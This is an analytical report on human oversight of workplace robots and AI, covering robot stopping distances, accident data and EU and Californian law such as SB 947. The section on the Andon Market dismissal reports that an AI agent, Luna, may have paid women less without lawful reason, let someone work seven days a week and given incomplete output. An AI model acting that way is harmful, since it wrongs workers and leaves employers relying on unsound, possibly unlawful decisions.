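These numbers are low compared with what employers may want. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) expect that a single factory may operate hundreds of humanoid robots. At a fan-out of ten, 300 robots would need 30 overseers working without a pause. An employer can raise the fan-out by letting one command direct several robots, or by reducing how often each robot needs help.

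Needless interventions use up attention too. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, argue that people step in when a robot looks unsafe to them, even if it would have avoided the obstacle. A person who underestimates how sharply a robot can turn will intervene too early. The researchers recorded where people stepped in, worked out which assumption about the robot's turning best explained those interventions, and programmed the robots to keep the distance that people expected. This significantly reduced needless interventions compared with a standard safety controller (p = 0.0328). The robots presumably had to take wider turns, but the overseer had more time for the robots that needed her.

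### Why a person cannot be the last barrier

Some dangers develop faster than anyone can press a button. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets out how far a robot must stay from a person if it is to stop before they touch. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the terms, which in simplified notation are:

*S* = *h*(*t* + *b*) + *rt* + *d* + *m*

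Here *h* is the person's speed towards the robot and *r* is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time *t* runs from when the danger arises until the robot begins to brake, *b* is the time the robot takes to brake, and *d* is the distance it covers while braking. The margin *m* allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and for how far a hand can reach into the danger zone before a sensor detects it.

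*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives 1.6 metres per second as the walking speed that another standard, ISO 13855, prescribes. Suppose a person walks at that speed, the robot moves at 1.0 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the margins add up to 0.2 metres. The table compares a sensor that triggers the brakes after 0.1 seconds with an attentive person who presses a stop button after 1.1 seconds.

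| Part of the distance | Sensor (0.1 s) | Person (1.1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's walking | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24 m |
| The robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 1.1 = 1.10 m |
| The robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 3.69 m |

The person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so every extra second the overseer takes to react adds 2.6 metres to the space needed. If they start two metres apart, they meet in less than 0.8 seconds, before the overseer has pressed anything. She would need nearly four metres of clear space around every robot, which defeats the purpose of putting robots and people in the same aisle. A reaction time of 1.1 seconds is also optimistic for someone watching ten robots on a screen.

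An automatic system can do much better. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field outside it. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear. As a person crosses the warning field, the robot slows in proportion to their remaining distance from the protective field, and it stops if they enter that field. If the protective field ended 1.1 metres from the robot and the warning field 2.1 metres from it, the robot would run at half speed with someone 1.6 metres away.

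Automatic protection also deteriorates. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a case where the robot reacts 60 milliseconds later, brakes less strongly and measures distance less accurately. The required distance between robot and person grows by almost a metre, to about 2.86 metres, with weaker braking accounting for 0.70 metres of the increase. A robot two metres from a person would then be too close, even though nobody had changed its settings. A safe distance is even harder to set for walking humanoids, because their stopping time depends on their balance and where they are in a step, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains.

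*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066 and puts the distance formulas in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply them. The edition also defines new terms, such as "separation distance" and "monitored standstill". In a monitored standstill, the robot keeps its power while a safety function checks that it does not move.

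In the second part of the standard, ISO distinguishes a protective stop from an emergency stop. A safeguard such as a scanner normally triggers the protective stop, while a person triggers the emergency stop. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the first part excludes applications with mobile platforms. The warehouse's cart therefore needs other standards, but the calculation still applies to it.

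### Robot deaths and injuries in the United States

Few people die in robot accidents at work. Larry Layne of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US research agency, searched national records of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78% of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance.

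Serious injuries are more common. Nathan Sanders and colleagues (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to the federal safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. OSHA says that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment, rather than in normal operation.

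Both counts are probably too low. Layne searched for keywords, so he would have missed a record that did not mention a robot, and the severe injury reports leave out states that run their own safety agencies. The death records also end before mobile robots became as common as they are now. Neither count includes how many hours people spent near robots, so neither can show whether robots are more dangerous than forklifts.

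The pattern of tasks is more useful than the totals. A scanner protects someone who walks up to a working robot, but a technician has to go inside the protected area, often with some safeguards switched off. Wanda Holbrook was in that position when she tried to clear a jam. Her death shows why a supervisor at a screen offers little protection during maintenance. Someone who can't see into the cell may even restart the machine the technician is repairing.

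### Oversight on the shop floor

The warehouse's employer should first take split-second decisions away from people. An automatic protective stop is the best-supported measure available, because anyone can check the calculation and measure the robot's braking. The employer should measure the braking again at regular intervals and after any change to the load, floor or software, since worn brakes can eliminate the safety margin without triggering an alarm.

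Maintenance needs a different safeguard, called lockout. Technicians cut the machine's power, put their own padlocks on the switch and keep the keys until they have finished. OSHA estimates that following its lockout rule prevents 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year across all kinds of machines. The estimate doesn't come from a trial, but the number of people struck during maintenance makes it plausible that lockout would prevent deaths caused by robots too. Lockout is especially important in this warehouse because the integrator can connect to the robot remotely. ISO's standard has clauses on remote control and on a "single point of control", which keeps a second control station from starting a robot while someone is working on it. Some jobs, such as teaching a robot a new movement, require power. For these, a technician can hold an enabling device, a switch that stops the robot when released.

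Anyone on the floor should be able to stop a robot, but only a few named people should be able to restart it. Mavridou and colleagues give the example of a person who authorises restarts after a failure. The employer should name someone for every shift, including nights and holidays, and give her the current map and a stop command that she has tested herself. No experiment cited here has measured the effect of naming a person. The recommendation is based on Sterz and colleagues' argument that the same person must have both power and knowledge. The tunnel experiment adds a reason to choose people who know the robot well, even if a newcomer seems equally confident.

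The overseer's work also needs limits. Mackworth's findings support a break or a change of task about every half hour, and Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in attention. The employer should also give her fewer robots than the fan-out formula allows. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that overseers are more likely to want to do their job properly if it is motivating and satisfying. This is reasonable, but a bonus for shipping more orders could easily outweigh that motivation.

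Logs let someone reconstruct what the robot did and what the overseer could see at the time. Sterz and colleagues include log files among the features that help people understand a system, but they argue this rather than measure it. Logs prevent nothing if nobody reads them, as Uber's rarely reviewed videos showed, so someone should read a sample every week, looking in particular for stops and sudden braking.

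A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but didn't, such as a cart that stops a hand's width from a picker's foot. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so they reveal dangerous corners sooner. The best precedent for reporting them is in American aviation, where NASA has collected more than two million confidential safety reports since 1976. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The number of reports suggests that people will admit mistakes when it is safe to do so, but nobody can say exactly how many crashes the system has prevented.

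Drills have somewhat better support. According to Sterz and colleagues, training that exposes people to a system's errors can help them recognise such errors later. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. The warehouse could simulate a fault on the overseer's screen a few times a week and tell her afterwards whether she caught it. This would give her practice and the feedback that reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Staff should rehearse physical stops too, because a picker who has never pressed the red button may hesitate to press it.

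The employer should not penalise anyone for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose a stop costs $200 in lost work and a collision with a rack costs $300,000. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is higher than 1 in 1,500, so most sensible stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. Punishing them would teach people to wait until they were certain, when it is usually too late to prevent the collision.

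There is little direct evidence on penalties. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that an overseer who must file a report each time she overrules a system may let errors pass. Needless stops do waste attention and money, and a picker could stop the robot just to rest, but the employer can look for patterns in the log without treating each stop as an offence. If several people keep stopping the robot at the same corner, the employer should change the robot's route.

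## What the law demands of human oversight at work

Naming a competent overseer and giving her a working stop command is good practice, and the law is starting to require parts of this. The main duty for the warehouse's robot is to let a person watch and stop it, while for the scheduling software it is to have a person review its decisions about workers, such as a warning for slow picking. The European Union has rules on both, but California's new act covers only decisions about workers.

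### The supervisor of a mobile robot

Older machinery law was not written for robots that drive themselves. The Machinery Directive of 2006 assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement, according to an EU document on the Austrian Parliament's website. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023), replaces that directive on 20 January 2027. It covers "autonomous mobile machinery", such as the warehouse's cart, and defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising it.

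Where relevant, the maker must give the robot a "supervisory function", a device for watching it remotely from time to time. The device must show the supervisor completely and accurately how the robot is operating and where it is, and alert her to dangers that need her intervention. She can use it only to stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position. The robot must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

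The robot must perform its safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving it orders, so she is not supposed to be the last safeguard against a collision. It must also work inside a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles near it, or both if the risks require it. These requirements fit the stopping-distance calculation, in which a person at a screen reacted far too slowly to protect someone in the aisle.

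One oddly drafted clause lets the supervisor act remotely only when she can see the robot and its surroundings, directly or indirectly, and the robot's protective devices are working. That is a good rule for starting a robot, but read literally it also applies to stopping one, so a supervisor whose camera had failed could not stop the robot from her desk. A maker can best avoid this problem by having the robot stop automatically when she loses the picture.

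These duties fall on the maker and concern the device more than the person using it. The function can be active even while the supervisor is asleep. The regulation does not limit how many robots she may watch or specify her training. Its ergonomic principles require makers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration, which fits the evidence on vigilance, but they set no time limit. Member states may add rules on how employers use machinery, and general European safety law already requires employers to assess risks and train their staff.

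The regulation is stricter about machines that learn. The maker must assess the risks it can foresee from the machine's intended learning, which should include those of a cart that learns to cut corners. If a safety function relies on machine learning that keeps changing its behaviour, an outside body must assess it before sale. Robots sold before 20 January 2027 can stay under the old directive, so a warehouse may run some carts under the old rules and others under the new ones.

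### Whom an employer must assign under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists certain uses of AI as high-risk. At work these include choosing whom to hire, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring and evaluating performance. The list also includes allocating tasks, but only when the allocation is based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits.

Article 14 tells the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

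- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a safe stop.

Article 26 adds duties for the organisation that uses the system, here the employer. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

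These articles nearly match the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. An employer could not satisfy Article 26 by naming the shift manager as overseer if head office had locked the software's settings, because she would have no authority over it. The Act is weaker on the overseer's alertness and motives. Warning her about over-reliance does not give her the time or rest she needs to catch errors. "Necessary support" could mean adequate time and regular breaks, but an employer could also claim that a manual and a helpline are enough.

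None of these duties applies to workplace systems yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027. The delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures were in place, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Parliament approved the amending law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Systems already on the market by the new date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so an employer that buys early may avoid the duties for years.

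The amending law also stops most of the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to AI in machinery, including robots, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Machinery law will therefore cover the warehouse's cart, while Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will cover AI software that scores the pickers. The employer may need two overseers, or one person with two different sets of skills.

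### Human review of decisions about workers in Europe

European workers already have some protection from automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) summarises Article 22 as a right, in principle, not to be subject to a decision based exclusively on automated processing. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a dismissal. An employer may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law permits it or the worker explicitly consents. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, the worker can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

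In its official English text, Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right would be almost worthless if a manager could take a dismissal outside the article just by clicking "approve", and courts have begun to prevent this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

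That December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A similar argument could apply to an AI agent that recommends dismissals, if a regional manager almost always follows its recommendations. But courts might not extend the ruling that far, because a dismissal recommendation differs from a credit score.

The Platform Work Directive has more detailed rules for people who find work through apps, such as food delivery apps. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Workers can ask for an explanation of other automated decisions too, and discuss the facts with a contact person who has the competence and authority to do so. If a worker requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision breached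 the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or compensate the worker.

The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the software, and those people need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. A platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work. At least every two years, it must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers and involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation.

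Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. The Commission urged them that day to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. This suggests that some had not finished, so couriers in those countries may have to wait for the full protection.

Convention No. 193 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, contains rules on platform work. Drafts provided for a written explanation of automated decisions and for review by a person. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification. Convention No. 193 will therefore matter most in countries that ratify it and have no comparable law.

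Neither the directive nor the convention covers the warehouse picker, because she does not find her work through a platform. A bicycle courier therefore has a stronger right to human review than someone with a permanent job, at least until the AI Act's duties begin. The difference arose because platforms were the first employers to manage large numbers of people almost entirely by software, but it is hard to defend now that warehouses and shops do so too.

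### California's two bills

California has passed a law covering ordinary employees, on its second attempt. State senator Jerry McNerney's first bill, SB 7, passed the legislature in September 2025 but did not become law. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, evaluation, promotion and job assignments. It would also have covered independent contractors and, in most cases, required employers to notify workers before using a system.

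Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 that October. He shared the concern that automated systems could harm workers, but he thought the bill imposed unfocused notice requirements on businesses using even harmless tools and restricted those tools too broadly. He also wanted to see how new state agency rules worked before adding legislation. ITPro quotes his objection but mistakenly connects it with the 2026 bill. LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025) records that the veto stood in March 2026.

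Employers' groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, had made similar objections, mainly that compliance would be costly. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) notes that employers adopt these systems to raise productivity or cut costs. Every notice and review reduces the saving. This objection is strong for a program that fills gaps in a rota, but weaker for hiring and pay, where a mistake can cost a worker far more than the employer spends on a notice.

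The unions wanted a person to remain in charge of decisions that can lead to someone losing their job. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored the bill, SB 947, and declared victory when Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) quotes the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, as saying that this and other new laws would ensure human oversight, limit surveillance and "put workers first".

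The unions won less than Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed. In February, his office promised "independent verification" whenever a system assisted in a decision to discipline or dismiss someone (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). The June version still required an independent investigation by a human reviewer (California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *SB 947*, 2026), but the final act does not. Successive drafts show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages and replaced a copy of twelve months of a worker's data with a description of it (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

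The remaining provisions take effect on 1 July 2027. The act, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. That person may use the data behind the output, or other information such as personnel files, managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

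When the employer informs the employee of the decision, it must also give her a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output. It must also name someone to contact and mention the ban on retaliation. On request, the employee receives a meaningful description of her own data that the system used.

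The act does not define "solely" or "primarily". An employer will naturally claim that the software was only one of many factors, since that frees it from the duties of corroboration and notice. The act partly deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

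An employer that complies with the act's notice requirements also does not have to follow substantially similar requirements in other state laws, with exceptions for privacy regulations and work quotas. A union can waive the whole act in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

### The Andon Market dismissal under SB 947

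Andon Labs dismissed its employee in 2026, before the act takes effect. If the same events happened after 1 July 2027, the company could meet most of the act's requirements fairly easily, as the table shows.

| Provision | How it would apply |
|---|---|
| Covers systems whose output assists or replaces human discretion | Luna's recommendation to dismiss would count |
| Bans sole reliance | Probably satisfied, because staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation |
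| Requires corroboration after primary reliance | The reviewer could check arrival times and the earlier written warning |
| Bans use of incomplete or misleading output | Would have ruled out Luna's first answer, which overlooked earlier warnings |
| Requires written notice | The conversation Luna advised would not be enough |
| Gives a right to a description of the data | The employee could ask what Luna had used on lateness, card use and ignored instructions |
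| Sets a $500 penalty per violation | About two days' rent for the shop |

The main dispute would be over whether Andon Labs relied "primarily" on Luna. The company could point out that its staff had reopened the matter, told Luna where to look and corrected its first answer. This would be a good legal defence but an awkward one, because the company's experiment attracted attention for an AI supposedly firing someone. The more the staff steered Luna, the weaker the employee's claim to a notice would be. The company would bear the burden of proof, so the outcome would probably depend on its chat records.

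Human review would not necessarily help the employee. The researcher's correction of Luna's first answer changed the recommendation from a warning to dismissal, and the clause on incomplete output is meant to encourage such corrections. The act is meant to produce accurate decisions, which will sometimes be bad for the worker.

It would also not address Luna's leniency. A reviewer could corroborate the output by confirming that the late arrivals happened, without considering that Luna had tolerated them for months. The act covers whether the software's output is sound and leaves the fairness of the penalty to other laws and to the employer.

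Some of Luna's other conduct might be a clearer problem. The act forbids an employer to use a system to violate any labour or civil rights law, and this ban extends beyond discipline. If there was no lawful reason for Luna to pay the women less, or if Luna broke state law by letting someone work seven days a week, Andon Labs could have breached SB 947 as well as the underlying laws. But an applicant whom Luna rejected after a short call would have no right to human review, because the act's review provisions do not cover hiring, which SB 7 would have covered.

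### Can the law prevent rubber-stamping?

The usual objection to all these laws is that the reviewer will approve whatever the machine recommends. The regional manager with forty dismissals to review could open each attendance record, see the same late arrivals the agent relied on, and record the decision as corroborated. That may well be lawful under SB 947, which lets her use the same data that produced the output. If a shop's time clock ran ten minutes fast, she would confirm the agent's mistake.

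TechRadar reports that the human reviewer must bring separate evidence, but the act only permits this. Requiring it would be a much better safeguard. The dropped requirement for an independent investigation might have led the manager to ask the employee for an explanation and learn about the faulty clock or a sick child.

The laws differ considerably in how far their wording guards against rubber-stamping.

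| Safeguard | AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer has competence and authority | Yes | Not in the text | Yes | No |
| Reviewer is protected if she overrides the system | No | No | Yes | Not expressly |
| Worker can put her side to a person | No | Yes, in some cases | Yes | Only a contact for information |
| Someone regularly evaluates the decisions | Employer monitors the system | No | Every two years or sooner | No |

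Competence and authority help but are not enough. Even very experienced radiologists often made mistakes when an AI system's suggestion was wrong, and a reviewer with authority may avoid using it if her manager wants the dismissals done quickly. The Platform Work Directive is the only one of the four laws that expressly protects her. California's act bans retaliation against people who help enforce it, so a reviewer whom the company punished for refusing to corroborate an output might argue that she had been doing that. No court has considered the argument.

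No law sets a minimum time for a review. The regional manager would need twenty hours to review forty cases at half an hour each, but only eighty minutes at two minutes each. The directive requires enough staff and the AI Act requires "necessary support", which gives a court some basis for calling two minutes inadequate, but SB 947 has no such standard.

The California penalty is also low. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour of a manager's time and costs $30. An employer that cared only about the $500 penalty would save money by skipping the review unless it expected the authorities to catch more than 6% of violations. This calculation understates the employer's risk in some respects, because one careless dismissal can involve several violations, and a court can award punitive damages and legal fees. But the employee cannot sue under the act, so she depends on the state's Labor Commissioner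 or a public prosecutor to take up her case. The European fines, if regulators impose them, are large enough to worry any company.

The provisions that create evidence answer the objection best. An employer that has to prove it complied with SB 947 needs a record of who reviewed the case and what she checked. A platform has to give written reasons that a worker can dispute. The Amsterdam ruling shows that judges are willing to examine whether a formal review had any substance, and a record makes this much easier. But such a lawsuit comes after the worker has lost her income, and few workers can afford one.

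Even a poor review may be better than none, because it gives the worker a named person to complain to. But the reviewer may become a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions she had no time to examine. SB 947 penalizes the employer rather than the reviewer, though it doesn't stop the employer from disciplining her for a careless approval.

### Machines that only assign tasks

Most instructions that machines give at work fall outside all these rules. The scheduling software in the warehouse, for example, assigns each order to the nearest idle picker. SB 947's review provisions do not apply, because sending a picker to shelf 14 is not discipline. The AI Act's list does not cover the software, because it ignores the picker's behaviour and traits. A single instruction is too minor for Article 22 of the GDPR, and the Platform Work Directive does not cover the picker's job.

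The laws also barely address the pace of work. No law discussed here requires a person to approve a target such as the pick rate at an Amazon warehouse. The Machinery Regulation directs makers to avoid "a machine-determined work rate", but this is a principle for designing equipment and would be hard to apply to a target that head office enters into a program. A separate California law makes employers disclose warehouse quotas in writing and bans quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, but employers can still set an exhausting pace between breaks.

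Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* finds a similar gap in European law. A system can satisfy the GDPR while imposing unreasonable targets and unfair schedules, and the AI Act doesn't cover tools too simple to count as AI. A basic timer that flags slow pickers may therefore face fewer rules than a sophisticated model that does the same thing.

When software assigns tasks, the harm comes mostly from the target and the rules behind its instructions. A person could review those a few times a year, together with the injuries and complaints that followed. Nobody could review every instruction that a scanner gives in a shift, and a bad one usually only makes the picker walk farther. The directive's two-yearly evaluation is a model for periodic review, which would cost an employer much less than reviewing each instruction.

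The European Commission may propose something similar in its planned Quality Jobs Act, which would extend rules on algorithmic management to ordinary employment. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* (2026) reports that it consulted unions and employers until 28 September 2026. Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) says the measures under study would make automated decisions transparent and subject to human supervision, and prevent excessive surveillance of workers. The Social Europe article argues that the act should go further, with independent human review, risk assessments and collective bargaining over how employers introduce such systems. It cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved productivity gains and improved job quality.

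Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible for the Quality Jobs Act, had hoped for its adoption in early December. Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* reports that the Commission was still preparing to present the act at the start of that month. Without a proposal, it was unclear whether the act would cover targets and task assignment. Once the Commission presented one, Parliament and the member states would have to agree on a text. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. If the Quality Jobs Act takes as long, a picker in Rotterdam will have to wait until late 2031 for it to take effect.
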